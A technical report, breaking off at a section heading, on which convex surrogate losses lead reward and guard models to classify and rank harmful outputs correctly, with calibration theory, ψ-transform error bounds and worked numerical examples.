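# Convex Surrogate Losses and the Harm Label: When a Trained Reward Model Classifies and Ranks Unsafe Outputs Correctly

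## Harm labels, reward models and the losses that train them

A reward model is a machine learning model that assigns a score to text written by a language model. Developers use the score in place of a human verdict. During training it steers the language model towards outputs that people would approve of, and after release it can be used to filter outputs. For safety, the reward model has to separate harmful outputs from benign ones, and the natural measure of its performance is the share of outputs it misclassifies. Minimising that share directly is computationally infeasible for most models, so training minimises a smoother quantity, called a convex surrogate loss, in the hope that a model with a small surrogate loss also makes few errors. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) shows when this is true for binary classifiers of any kind, and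 most of the vocabulary comes from that article.

### What the score does

A completion is a language model's output for a given prompt. We write $x$ for a prompt and its completion together, and $f(x)$ for the harm score, the real number that the reward model gives them. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses positive scores for harmful responses and negative scores for harmless ones. In this report too, a positive $f(x)$ means "harmful", and the reward is $-f(x)$.

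Most reward models are adapted language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction, in which a small linear layer turns the network's final hidden state (its internal numerical summary of the text) into one number. Guard models, which check prompts and completions for unsafe content, instead generate a text answer to a moderation question, and the software compares the probabilities they assign to "safe" and "unsafe". The logarithm of the ratio of the "unsafe" probability to the "safe" probability is a harm score in the sense above.

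A filter uses only the sign of $f$, blocking a completion if the score is positive and allowing it otherwise. Reinforcement learning can also use the size of the score. The language model writes completions, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes the high-reward completions more likely. *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses a guard model's probability of "safe" as the reward, normalised so that the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" sum to 1. This reward lies between 0 and 1 and equals $1/(1+e^{f})$ in terms of the harm score. For GPT-5, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) multiplied a safety score between 0 and 1 by a helpfulness score on the same scale, so a completion with a severe violation gets zero reward however helpful it is.

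A yes-or-no verdict alone can also serve as a training reward. Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) built the guard model Qwen3Guard as a filter, then used its verdicts as a reward of 1 for safe and 0 for anything else. In the non-thinking mode of a small model, Qwen3-4B, the share of safe responses rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, as judged by a different model, and refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Refusals are usually safe and the reward had no term for helpfulness, so the rise in refusals can be explained without classification errors. A second version of the reward, which scored helpfulness and penalised refusals, gave 86.5% safe responses and 5.3% refusals.

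Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) argue in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* that classifiers cannot serve as rewards inside the training loop, because their probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. Qwen's result suggests that "cannot" is too strong. However, a reward with only two values still gives the optimiser no way to distinguish a borderline violation from a grave one.

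### Harm labels and comparisons

People supply safety data in two forms. A harm label records whether a single completion is harmful, and a comparison records which of two completions for the same prompt is more harmful.

Dai and colleagues collected both labels and rankings. Their crowdworkers first labelled each question-and-answer pair, and could mark it "safe" only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked two answers to the same question, separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. One of the questions was how to become a serial killer. One answer refused and mentioned the legal risks, while the other gave a fuller and better organised reply. The refusal gets the label $-1$ and ranks higher for harmlessness, but the fuller reply, labelled $+1$, ranks higher for helpfulness.

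Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, did the same on a larger scale, with 166,800 comparisons and harm labels for 265,000 question-answer pairs. They trained a moderation filter on the labels and used the preference data for reinforcement learning. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) uses the dataset to teach a reward model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. Other datasets contain only comparisons. According to *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), annotators for the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF elicited potentially harmful responses and picked the more harmful one. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, partly because the dataset is so widely used.

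Comparisons and harm labels carry different information. We can't tell from a comparison alone whether either completion is harmful, since both may be benign or both dangerous. If both are labeled "harmful", the labels don't show which is worse.

Labels can still be worth paying for when a developer could instead use a model that reasons about a written policy. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform the company's model of that type. OpenAI also used human judgments to train its in-house reasoning tool. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* says the company rewarded the tool for matching experts' correct judgments.

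### The best possible error rate

The harm indicator encodes the label as 1 for a harmful completion and 0 for a benign one. Formulas that multiply the label by the score use $y$, which encodes the label as $+1$ or $-1$ instead.

Annotators disagree, so the same completion can receive either label. The harm probability $\eta(x)$ is the probability that a given prompt and completion would be labelled harmful, and it depends on who does the labelling. Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial", which users can count as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On the prompts of one benchmark, Aegis, the largest version's F1 score, which reflects both missed harms and false alarms, was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, it was 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The better mode differed because the two benchmarks' annotators had different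 thresholds for harm.

The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so its average over all completions is the error rate. If a completion is harmful with probability $\eta$, calling it harmful is wrong with probability $1-\eta$, and calling it benign is wrong with probability $\eta$. The better label is therefore "harmful" exactly when $\eta$ exceeds one half, and the better label is still wrong with probability $\min(\eta, 1-\eta)$. The Bayes-optimal classifier chooses the better label for every completion, so no other rule has a lower error rate.

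Suppose a language model's outputs fall into four kinds. Kind A might be working instructions for a weapon, B a vicious insult in a role-play, C a frank answer about drug doses, and D everyday help that few people would object to.

| Kind | Share of outputs | Harm probability | Best decision | Error within the kind | Added to the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.95 | harmful | 5% | 0.25 points |
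| B | 10% | 0.60 | harmful | 40% | 4.00 points |
| C | 25% | 0.30 | benign | 30% | 7.50 points |
| D | 60% | 0.02 | benign | 2% | 1.20 points |

The last column adds up to 12.95%, the lowest possible error rate. More than half of it comes from kind C, where three in ten labels disagree with the correct decision. A larger network or more training data would not lower this minimum as long as the labels come from the same people. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of the minimum error rate. The moderation model of Ji and colleagues agreed with 93% of the labels in their test, and the other 7% could be mistakes by the model, disagreement among annotators, or both.

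A classifier that classifies every output as benign would be wrong on 19.45% of outputs here, the overall share with harmful labels. Its excess risk, meaning its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss any function could achieve, is 6.5 percentage points, of which 4.5 come from misclassifying A and 2 from misclassifying B.

### Why training uses a surrogate

Networks learn by gradient descent, which uses the slope of the loss to change the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Suppose a harmful completion has a score of $-0.5$, so the model wrongly passes it. Raising the score to $-0.4$ is an improvement, but the decision is still wrong and the 0-1 loss is still 1. The loss is flat on both sides of zero and jumps at zero, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021)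 says that the stochastic gradient method "fails entirely" on this objective. Other algorithms do not solve the problem in general, because finding the rule with the fewest errors on a dataset is NP-hard even for linear rules, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time.

The way out is to replace the jump with a slope. The margin is the label times the score, $m = y f(x)$. It is positive when the decision is right, negative when it is wrong, and large when the score is far from zero. A convex surrogate loss $\varphi(m)$ is a convex function of the margin, one whose graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) lists the four common choices, which look like this when written in terms of the margin:

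| Loss | Formula | $m=-2$ | $m=-0.5$ | $m=0.5$ | $m=2$ | $m=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if wrong, else 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | 2.13 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | $e^{-m}$ | 7.39 | 1.65 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Squared | $(1-m)^2$ | 9 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 9 |

The logistic loss matters most for reward models, and Dai and colleagues applied it to their harm labels. Its slope is $-1/(1+e^{m})$. For the missed completion at margin $-0.5$, the slope is about $-0.62$, so training strongly raises the margin. At margin 4, the slope is only about $-0.02$. Unlike the other losses, the squared loss increases again once the margin passes 1, so it assigns a confident correct score of 4 the same loss as a wrong score of $-2$.

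Convexity guarantees less for a modern reward model than it did for the classifiers of 2006. If the score is a linear function of the weights, the average surrogate loss is convex in the weights, and gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. This holds when developers train only the final linear layer and freeze the rest of the network. When they train the whole network, the loss is still convex in the score but no longer in the weights, so whether training gets near the minimum is an empirical question.

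Three of the surrogates in the table are never below the 0-1 loss, and the same is true of the logistic loss once it is divided by $\log 2$. The average of any of these losses is therefore an upper bound on the error rate, but the bound can be too loose to be useful. In the running example, the lowest average hinge loss that any score can reach is 0.259, twice the best error rate, so the bound is at best 25.9%. Labeling every output benign gives a lower error rate than that. A useful guarantee has to concern the decisions made by the score that minimizes the surrogate, which is what calibration addresses.

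### Two meanings of calibration

Fix a completion with harm probability $\eta$ and give it the score $s$. Its expected surrogate loss is

$$C_\eta(s) = \eta\,\varphi(s) + (1-\eta)\,\varphi(-s).$$

A surrogate is classification-calibrated if, for every $\eta$ other than one half, the lowest attainable value of $C_\eta$ is strictly larger when $s$ must be zero or have the wrong sign than when $s$ is unrestricted. Minimising the loss at each input then gives a score with the same sign as the Bayes-optimal decision. All four surrogates above are classification-calibrated, by a theorem of Bartlett and colleagues.

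Classification calibration is a property of a loss function, whereas probability calibration is a property of a trained model's predicted probabilities. A model is probability-calibrated if about 70% of the completions to which it gives a 70% probability of harm are harmful, and the same holds for every other probability. Good probabilities don't guarantee good decisions, or vice versa. A model that gives every completion in the running example a harm probability of 19.45% is perfectly probability-calibrated but never flags anything. Another that gives 99% to A and B and 1% to C and D makes every decision correctly, but only 72% of the completions it rates at 99% are harmful.

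Real guard models err in the second direction. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the expected calibration error of nine guard models on 12 benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. This measure groups predictions into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. Several models put most of their predictions between 90% and 100% confidence. On prompts written to defeat safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. The problem persists in newer models. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports average calibration errors from 8.75% to 25.77% across 13 guard models. The 99%-or-1% model just described would have an error of 11.95%, within that range, even though none of its decisions could be improved.

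### Deciding and ranking

Correct decisions also don't guarantee that the scores are in the right order. If A scores 1, B scores 2, C scores $-2$ and D scores $-1$, every sign is right, but the insult ranks as more harmful than the weapon instructions, and everyday help ranks as more harmful than the advice on drug doses. The error would not show up in a filter with its cut-off at zero, but it would in reinforcement learning, which rewards the language model for moving from one completion to another with a lower harm score.

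Ranking has its own 0-1 loss, which is 1 when the difference between two scores has the wrong sign. Mohri and Zhong (2026) note in *Mind the Gap* that this loss is as discontinuous as the one for single decisions, and that preference training also replaces it with a convex surrogate, usually the logistic loss of the score difference. This surrogate corresponds to the Bradley-Terry model of how people choose between two options. Because it depends only on score differences, adding 10 to all four scores above would leave it unchanged for every pair, but a filter with its cut-off at zero would then block every completion.

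## Which convex losses recover the correct safe or unsafe decision

A convex surrogate's slope at margin zero determines whether it leads to the right safe/unsafe decisions. A model's average surrogate loss is the average over completions of the expected loss $C_\eta(s) = \eta\,\varphi(s) + (1-\eta)\,\varphi(-s)$. If the score of one completion doesn't restrict the score of another, minimising this average means minimising $C_\eta(s)$ separately for each completion.

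### The definition at a single completion

Classification calibration compares two quantities:

$$H(\eta) = \inf_{s} C_\eta(s), \qquad H^-(\eta) = \inf_{s\,:\,s(2\eta-1)\le 0} C_\eta(s).$$

$H(\eta)$ is the lowest expected loss that any score can approach, and $H^-(\eta)$ is the lowest that a score can approach if it must be zero or have the wrong sign. A loss is calibrated if $H^-(\eta) > H(\eta)$ for every $\eta$ except one half, where both labels are equally good.

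The role-play insult from the running example (kind B) has a harm probability of 0.60. Under the logistic loss, its expected loss is 0.913 at a score of $-1$ and 0.693 at a score of 0. The expected loss reaches its minimum of 0.673 at a score of 0.405, then rises to 0.713 at a score of 1. So $H(0.6)$ is 0.673 and $H^-(0.6)$ is 0.693. The gap is small, but calibration requires only that it be positive.

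Calibration concerns only the lowest point of the curve. A score of 1 gives the right decision about the insult but has a higher expected loss than a score just below zero, which gives the wrong decision. So even with a calibrated surrogate, a lower surrogate loss can come with a worse decision if the model is still some way from the minimum.

The definition uses infima because a minimising score may not exist. If every annotator would call a completion harmful, the logistic loss keeps falling as the score rises, so no finite score reaches the infimum $H(1) = 0$. The sigmoid loss $1-\tanh(km)$ with $k>0$, an example from Bartlett and colleagues, has no minimising score for any $\eta$ except one half, where every score is equally good. This loss is calibrated but not convex, so the definition covers more losses than the theorem below.

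Bartlett and colleagues prove that a non-negative loss is calibrated if and only if, for every distribution of completions and labels, any sequence of scoring functions that brings the average surrogate loss down to its lowest possible value also brings the error rate down to the Bayes-optimal one. Calibration is necessary because an uncalibrated loss has some harm probability above one half for which scores of zero or below can bring the expected loss arbitrarily close to its minimum. If the distribution contained only a single completion with that harm probability, training could drive the surrogate loss to its minimum while the filter still passed the completion.

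### The slope at zero

Bartlett and colleagues show that a convex loss $\varphi$ is classification-calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at 0 and $\varphi'(0) < 0$. The logistic loss has slope $-\tfrac12$ at 0, the exponential and hinge losses have slope $-1$, and the squared loss has slope $-2$, so all four are classification-calibrated. The condition depends only on the loss's behavior at 0, so calibration is unaffected by the hinge loss's kink at margin 1 or the squared loss's rise beyond margin 1.

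To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose that $\eta > \tfrac12$. The slope of $C_\eta$ at $s=0$ is $(2\eta-1)\varphi'(0)$, which is negative, so some small positive score has a lower expected loss than zero does. Because $C_\eta$ is convex, it never falls below its tangent at zero, which rises to the left, so every negative score has an expected loss above $\varphi(0)$. The lowest expected loss over scores $s \le 0$ is therefore $H^-(\eta)=\varphi(0)$, which is higher than the loss at that small positive score. The same argument with the signs reversed covers $\eta < \tfrac12$.

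A convex loss can fail the test in two ways. One is to have a nonnegative slope at zero. For $\eta>\tfrac12$, the tangent to $C_\eta$ at zero is then flat or rising, so no positive score has a lower expected loss than a score of zero.

The other way to fail is a kink at zero, and this one is easier to introduce by accident. Suppose that the loss falls at rate $a$ just to the left of zero and at a slower rate $b \ge 0$ just to the right. Nudge the score up from zero by a small amount. With probability $\eta$ the label is "harmful", the margin is now positive, and the loss has fallen at rate $b$. With probability $1-\eta$ the label is "benign", the margin is now negative, and the loss has risen at the faster rate $a$. The nudge raises the expected loss if $(1-\eta)a > \eta b$. By the same reasoning, a nudge downwards raises it if $\eta a > (1-\eta) b$. Neither nudge helps when

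$$\frac{b}{a+b} \;\le\; \eta \;\le\; \frac{a}{a+b},$$

and since $C_\eta$ is convex, a point that no small nudge improves is a global minimum. For every completion in this band, a score of exactly zero is as good as the surrogate can get. If $a=b$ there is no kink and the band shrinks to the single point one half.

Bartlett and colleagues give an example that doubles the exponent of the exponential loss for wrong decisions, so that $\varphi(m) = e^{-2m}$ for $m \le 0$ and $e^{-m}$ for $m>0$. This loss is strictly convex and decreasing, and a developer might well choose it to be stricter about mistakes. Here $a=2$ and $b=1$, so the band runs from one third to two thirds. The insult, at 0.60, falls inside the band and gets a score of zero, so a filter that blocks only positive scores lets it through. The error rate is 14.95% where 12.95% was possible, and even unlimited training data would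 not lower it.

Completions outside the band still get the right sign. If annotators always agreed, every harm probability would be 0 or 1 and this loss would make no wrong decisions. The kink causes wrong decisions on contested completions, which are common in safety data.

Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, had reached a similar result by a different route. At the time, most of the literature treated the convex loss as a computational shortcut. The logistic loss could also be justified as maximum likelihood (choosing the model under which the observed labels are most probable), but that argument did not apply to the hinge loss, which seemed to work just as well in practice. Zhang's theorem covers both. It assumes that the minimising score is positive whenever $\eta>\tfrac12$, and it sets a condition on how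 quickly the gap between the expected loss at score zero and the minimum expected loss grows as $\eta$ moves away from $\tfrac12$. Under these assumptions, a small excess surrogate loss implies a small excess error rate. Bartlett and colleagues weakened the assumptions and, for convex losses, replaced them with the check on the slope.

### The minimising scores

The slope test settles the sign of the best score. Its size depends on the loss. Where $\varphi$ is differentiable, setting the derivative of $C_\eta$ to zero gives

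$$\eta\,\varphi'(s) = (1-\eta)\,\varphi'(-s).$$

For the logistic loss, $\varphi'(m) = -1/(1+e^{m})$, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} = \frac{1+e^{s}}{1+e^{-s}} = e^{s},$$

so the best score is the log-odds of harm, $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. For the exponential loss the condition is $\eta e^{-s} = (1-\eta)e^{s}$, which gives half the log-odds. For the squared loss it is $\eta(1-s) = (1-\eta)(1+s)$, and the terms in $\eta s$ cancel to leave $s = 2\eta-1$.

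The hinge loss needs a separate argument because of its kink. For scores $s$ between $-1$ and $1$, its expected loss is $1+(1-2\eta)s$, a straight line that falls towards the endpoint with the correct sign. Past that endpoint, the expected loss rises, or stays flat if the label is certain. The expected loss is therefore lowest at $+1$ if $\eta>\tfrac12$ and at $-1$ if $\eta<\tfrac12$.

The table applies these formulas to the four kinds of output. The last row is the exponential loss with the doubled exponent.

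| Loss | Slope at 0 | Best score | A (0.95) | B (0.60) | C (0.30) | D (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $-0.5$ | $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | 2.94 | 0.41 | $-0.85$ | $-3.89$ |
| Exponential | $-1$ | $\tfrac12\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | 1.47 | 0.20 | $-0.42$ | $-1.95$ |
| Squared | $-2$ | $2\eta-1$ | 0.90 | 0.20 | $-0.40$ | $-0.96$ |
| Hinge | $-1$ | $\pm1$ | 1 | 1 | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| Kinked exponential | $-2$ left, $-1$ right | 0 from $\tfrac13$ to $\tfrac23$ | 0.75 | 0 | $-0.05$ | $-1.07$ |

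The four calibrated losses lead to the same decisions but different scores. We can recover the harm probability from the logistic, exponential and squared scores. With the logistic loss, for example, $\eta = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. This is why Zhang describes minimising a convex loss as, in general, a way of estimating probabilities. The hinge loss is an exception because it gives weapon instructions and a contested insult the same score of 1, which shows only that the harm probability is above one half.

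Much of this carries over to guard models that generate their verdict as text. If "safe" and "unsafe" are the only possible verdicts, the usual training loss, minus the log-probability of the correct verdict, is exactly the logistic loss applied to the log-ratio score. At the minimum of this loss, the harm score $f$ equals the log-odds, so the reward that *ThinkSafe* uses, $1/(1+e^{f})$, equals $1-\eta$, the probability that annotators would call the completion benign.

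If the squared loss is set to zero for every margin above 1, the best score remains $2\eta-1$ for every completion whose label is uncertain. The best score changes only when the label is certain, since any score of 1 or more is then optimal for a harmful completion.

Some calibrated losses have best scores very close to zero. Bartlett and colleagues include $|1-m|^5$, from the boosting algorithm ARC–X4, among their examples. Under this loss, the insult's best score is 0.05, which has the correct sign, but a small fitting error could flip it.

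### The perceptron loss

Removing the 1 from the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$, gives the perceptron loss, $\max(0,-m)$. This loss is convex, is zero for every correct decision, and grows in proportion to how wrong a decision is. But it has a kink at zero, with slope $-1$ on the left and 0 on the right, so $a=1$ and $b=0$. The band of harm probabilities for which zero is optimal therefore runs from 0 to 1.

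The expected perceptron loss is $(1-\eta)s$ for a positive score and $\eta|s|$ for a negative one. Neither can be below zero, and a score of 0 gives an expected loss of zero whatever the harm probability. So $H(\eta) = H^-(\eta) = 0$ for every $\eta$, and the loss is not calibrated at any $\eta$. A model that gives every output in the running example a score of zero minimises the perceptron loss, but used as a filter, it blocks nothing and is wrong on 19.45% of outputs.

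An incorrect score close to zero can also have a lower expected loss than a correct one. For the insult, a correct score of 0.01 has an expected loss of 0.004, while an incorrect score of $-0.001$ has an expected loss of 0.0006. Dividing all of a model's scores by 1,000 divides its loss by 1,000 without changing any decision, so a model can get arbitrarily close to the minimum loss with any set of decisions, even if it is wrong about every completion.

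Restoring a margin $\gamma > 0$ fixes the problem. The loss $\max(0,\gamma - m)$ has its kink at $\gamma$ and slope $-1$ at zero, so it passes the test. It is a rescaled hinge loss, with best scores of $+\gamma$ and $-\gamma$. The loss is calibrated however small the margin is, but the penalty for a wrong sign shrinks with the margin. For the insult, the gap between $H^-$ and $H$ is $0.2\gamma$.

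### RePO and the convex envelope

*RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the perceptron loss to train language models on comparisons. It builds on DPO and its simplified successor SimPO, which fit a language model to human preferences without a separate reward model, and replaces their logistic loss with a ReLU, the function $\max(0,z)$. Part of the theoretical case for RePO is that this loss is the convex envelope of the 0-1 loss, meaning the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds it. That is the wrong property to look for when the goal is correct decisions, even though the envelope is in a sense the closest convex approximation from below.

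If the margin can be any real number, the envelope is the constant 0, which is useless. A convex function that never exceeds 1 on the whole real line must be constant, because any slope would eventually carry it past 1. The 0-1 loss is 0 for correct decisions, so the largest constant beneath it is 0. Restricting the margin to a bounded range, say from $-K$ to $K$, gives a nonconstant envelope. It falls in a straight line from 1 at margin $-K$ to 0 at margin 0, then stays at 0. Its formula is $\max(0,-m/K)$, the perceptron loss divided by $K$.

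The convex envelope of the 0-1 loss is therefore not calibrated. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that any calibrated loss, multiplied by a suitable constant, lies on or above the 0-1 loss everywhere. No constant can achieve this for the envelope, because it falls to 0 at margin zero, where the 0-1 loss still jumps to 1 for the slightest error. A loss can also be calibrated without being an envelope. The logistic loss is calibrated, but at a margin of 2 it is 0.13 while the 0-1 loss is 0, and an envelope never lies above the 0-1 loss.

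RePO avoids the problem because its training loss has a margin. Let $M$ be the average log-probability per token of the preferred completion minus that of the rejected one. RePO minimises $\max(0,\gamma - M)$, where the threshold $\gamma$ is the only hyperparameter left to tune. Pairs in which the preferred completion already leads by $\gamma$ drop out of training. For any positive $\gamma$, this is a rescaled hinge loss with slope $-1$ at $M=0$. Up to scale, it is then the envelope of a shifted 0-1 loss that counts a pair as wrong until the lead reaches $\gamma$, rather than of the 0-1 loss itself. The calibration guarantee therefore applies when $\gamma$ is positive, while the envelope argument applies at $\gamma=0$, where a model can minimise the loss by giving both completions in every pair the same average log-probability.

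The threshold also matters in the experiments, though for another reason. Wu and colleagues found that $\gamma$ was essential for preventing over-optimisation, because it filters out pairs that the model already gets right. With the threshold, RePO matched or beat DPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. These benchmarks test the general quality of a chatbot's answers, so the results are evidence that the thresholded loss works for training. They provide little evidence about whether it makes correct decisions about harm, and none about the envelope argument.

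Wu and colleagues also describe RePO as the limit of SimPO as a scale parameter $\beta$ goes to infinity, and here too the threshold makes the difference. Dividing the logistic loss by $\beta$ to keep its size comparable, we get

$$\frac1\beta\log\!\left(1+e^{\beta(\gamma-m)}\right) \;\longrightarrow\; \max(0,\gamma-m) \quad\text{as } \beta\to\infty.$$

*Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates* (Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin, 2014) studies this family for labelled examples with the threshold fixed at 1, where every member is calibrated and so is the limit, the hinge loss. With the threshold at 0, each member is still calibrated for finite $\beta$, because it is a rescaled logistic loss, but its best score is the log-odds divided by $\beta$. For the weapon instructions, that score is 2.94 at $\beta=1$, 0.29 at $\beta=10$ and 0.03 at $\beta=100$. As $\beta$ grows, the scores approach zero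 and these calibrated losses converge to a loss that is not calibrated.

This analysis treats each pair in isolation, but the score differences must be consistent across pairs, so the theorem for single labels does not automatically apply to comparisons.

### What the theorem assumes

Bartlett and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a trained classifier may fall short of the best error rate: the training sample is finite, the model class may not contain a good enough function, and the surrogate is not the loss we care about. The calibration theorem isolates the third reason by excluding the first two. It uses exact expectations, as if the developer had unlimited labelled data, and lets the score be any measurable function, which rules out only functions too irregular to have a well-defined average. It also assumes that training finds the minimum.

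No reward model meets these conditions. With a limited model class, the scores of different completions depend on each other, so the loss can't be minimised separately at each one. With limited data, the minimum of the average training loss only estimates the minimum in the theorem. Ko, Suh and Huo (2023), in *On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers*, analyse networks trained with the logistic loss on $n$ labelled examples. They prove that, for the broad class of problems they consider, no method can guarantee an excess error rate that shrinks faster than about $n^{-1/3}$. At that rate, halving the excess takes eight times as many labels.

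Calibrated losses also differ from one another under these conditions. In *Non-asymptotic Excess Risk Bounds for Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Shen, Jiao and colleagues (2021) derive error bounds for the same four losses when the classifier is a convolutional network. The constant in the bound grows polynomially with the input dimension for the logistic and hinge losses, but exponentially for the exponential loss. They attribute the difference to how steep each loss can get. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in size, while the exponential loss gets steeper without limit as the margin falls, so a single badly misclassified example, or a single wrong label, can dominate the average.

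## From excess training loss to missed harms: error bounds, rare harms and unequal costs

A calibrated loss leads to the right decisions if training brings the surrogate loss to its minimum. Real training stops above the minimum, and Bartlett and colleagues use a function they call the $\psi$-transform to bound how many wrong decisions the remaining excess loss allows.

### The ψ-transform

A wrong decision about a completion with harm probability $\eta$ raises the expected error by $\theta = |2\eta-1|$. For the role-play insult, with $\eta=0.6$, passing it is wrong 60% of the time and blocking it is wrong 40% of the time, so $\theta$ is 0.2. The wrong decision also raises the surrogate loss, from $H(\eta)$ at best to at least $H^-(\eta)$. The $\psi$-transform expresses this second increase in terms of the first:

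$$\psi(\theta) = H^-\!\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right) - H\!\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right).$$

For a convex calibrated loss, $H^-$ is always $\varphi(0)$, so $\psi(\theta) = \varphi(0) - H\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right)$. For other losses, the difference between $H^-$ and $H$ may not be convex, so Bartlett and colleagues use the largest convex function that lies on or below it.

Averaging over completions gives a bound for the whole model. The excess error is the average of $\theta$, counting zero for every completion the model gets right. The excess surrogate loss is at least the average of $\psi(\theta)$ over the same completions. Since $\psi$ is convex, Jensen's inequality says that $\psi$ of an average is at most the average of $\psi$, and therefore

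$$\psi(\text{excess error}) \;\le\; \text{excess surrogate loss}.$$

This bound holds for every scoring function and every distribution of completions and labels. Without assumptions about the distribution, no bound of this form can be tighter. For any $\theta$, Bartlett and colleagues construct a case with an excess error of exactly $\theta$ and an excess loss as close to $\psi(\theta)$ as we like.

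This bound on the excess error falls to zero with perfect training. In *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions*, Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016) contrast such bounds with the looser one that holds because the surrogate lies above the 0-1 loss.

### Four losses compared

To find $\psi$ for a loss, we substitute $\eta = (1+\theta)/2$ into its lowest expected loss $H(\eta)$ and subtract the result from $\varphi(0)$. For the hinge loss, $H(\eta) = 2\min(\eta,1-\eta)$ becomes $1-\theta$, and $\varphi(0)=1$, so $\psi(\theta)=\theta$. The same steps give $\psi for the other three losses, with $\varphi(0)=\log 2$ for the logistic loss and $\varphi(0)=1$ for the other two.

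| Loss | $H(\eta)$ | $\psi(\theta)$ | Bound on excess error at an excess loss of 0.02 | Excess loss needed for a bound of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $2\min(\eta,1-\eta)$ | $\theta$ | 2 points | 0.001 |
| Squared | $4\eta(1-\eta)$ | $\theta^2$ | 14 points | 0.000001 |
| Exponential | $2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}$ | $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ | 20 points | 0.0000005 |
| Logistic | $-\eta\log\eta-(1-\eta)\log(1-\eta)$ | $\tfrac12\left[(1+\theta)\log(1+\theta)+(1-\theta)\log(1-\theta)\right]$ | 20 points | 0.0000005 |

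The logistic formula is awkward to invert, but its power series starts with $\theta^2/2 + \theta^4/12$ and has only positive terms, so $\psi(\theta)\ge\theta^2/2$. This gives

$$\text{excess error} \;\le\; \sqrt{2\times\text{excess logistic loss}}.$$

Zhang had obtained the same inequality by using the fact that the excess logistic loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here the distributions are given by the true harm probability $\eta$ and the model's estimate $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and the divergence is at least twice the squared difference between these two probabilities.

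With natural logarithms, the logistic loss is in nats. An excess loss of 0.02 nats allows an excess error of up to $\sqrt{0.04}=0.2$, or 20 percentage points. An error this large can occur. If every output were like the insult and the model gave each a score of zero, the excess loss would be 0.0201 nats and the error rate could be 60% where 40% was possible. Because of the square root, halving the bound requires reducing the excess loss to a quarter. A bound of 0.1 percentage points requires an excess loss of $0.001^2/2 = 0.0000005$ nats.

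Nobody could check that a model had reached such a figure. In the running example, the logistic loss of even the best possible model has a standard deviation of about 0.55 nats across labelled outputs, so estimating its average to within 0.0000005 nats would take more than a trillion labels. Estimating the error rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 110,000 labels. The bound is useful for proving that errors shrink as training improves, but much less useful for certifying a particular filter.

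The hinge loss looks far better in the table, partly because of scale. Passing the insult with a score of zero adds 0.2 to the expected hinge loss but only 0.02 to the expected logistic loss, so the same mistakes leave a hinge-trained model with a larger excess loss. The bound is a straight line for the hinge loss and a square root for the other three, and this difference in shape doesn't depend on scale.

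Researchers long suspected that a convex loss could not both be smooth, with a slope that changes gradually, and have a straight-line bound. Smoothness makes optimisation and estimation easier, but when Mahdavi and colleagues smoothed the kink of the hinge loss, they found that more smoothing gave a weaker bound. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (Cao, Bao and colleagues, 2025) shows how to have both by building the structure of the decision problem into the loss. With two labels and the logistic loss as the starting point, the new loss is a straight line of slope $-\tfrac12$ for margins between $-1$ and 1, with logistic curves on either side. The best score is the log-odds of harm moved one unit further from zero, so we can still recover the harm probability. A score with the wrong sign is at least one unit from the best score, and the expected loss changes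 at a rate of $\theta/2$ over that unit. The excess error is therefore at most twice the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.02 nats now allows at most 4 percentage points of excess error instead of 20. But passing the insult adds 0.12 nats under this loss, six times as much as before, so a model has to make better decisions to reach the same excess loss.

### When few completions are contested

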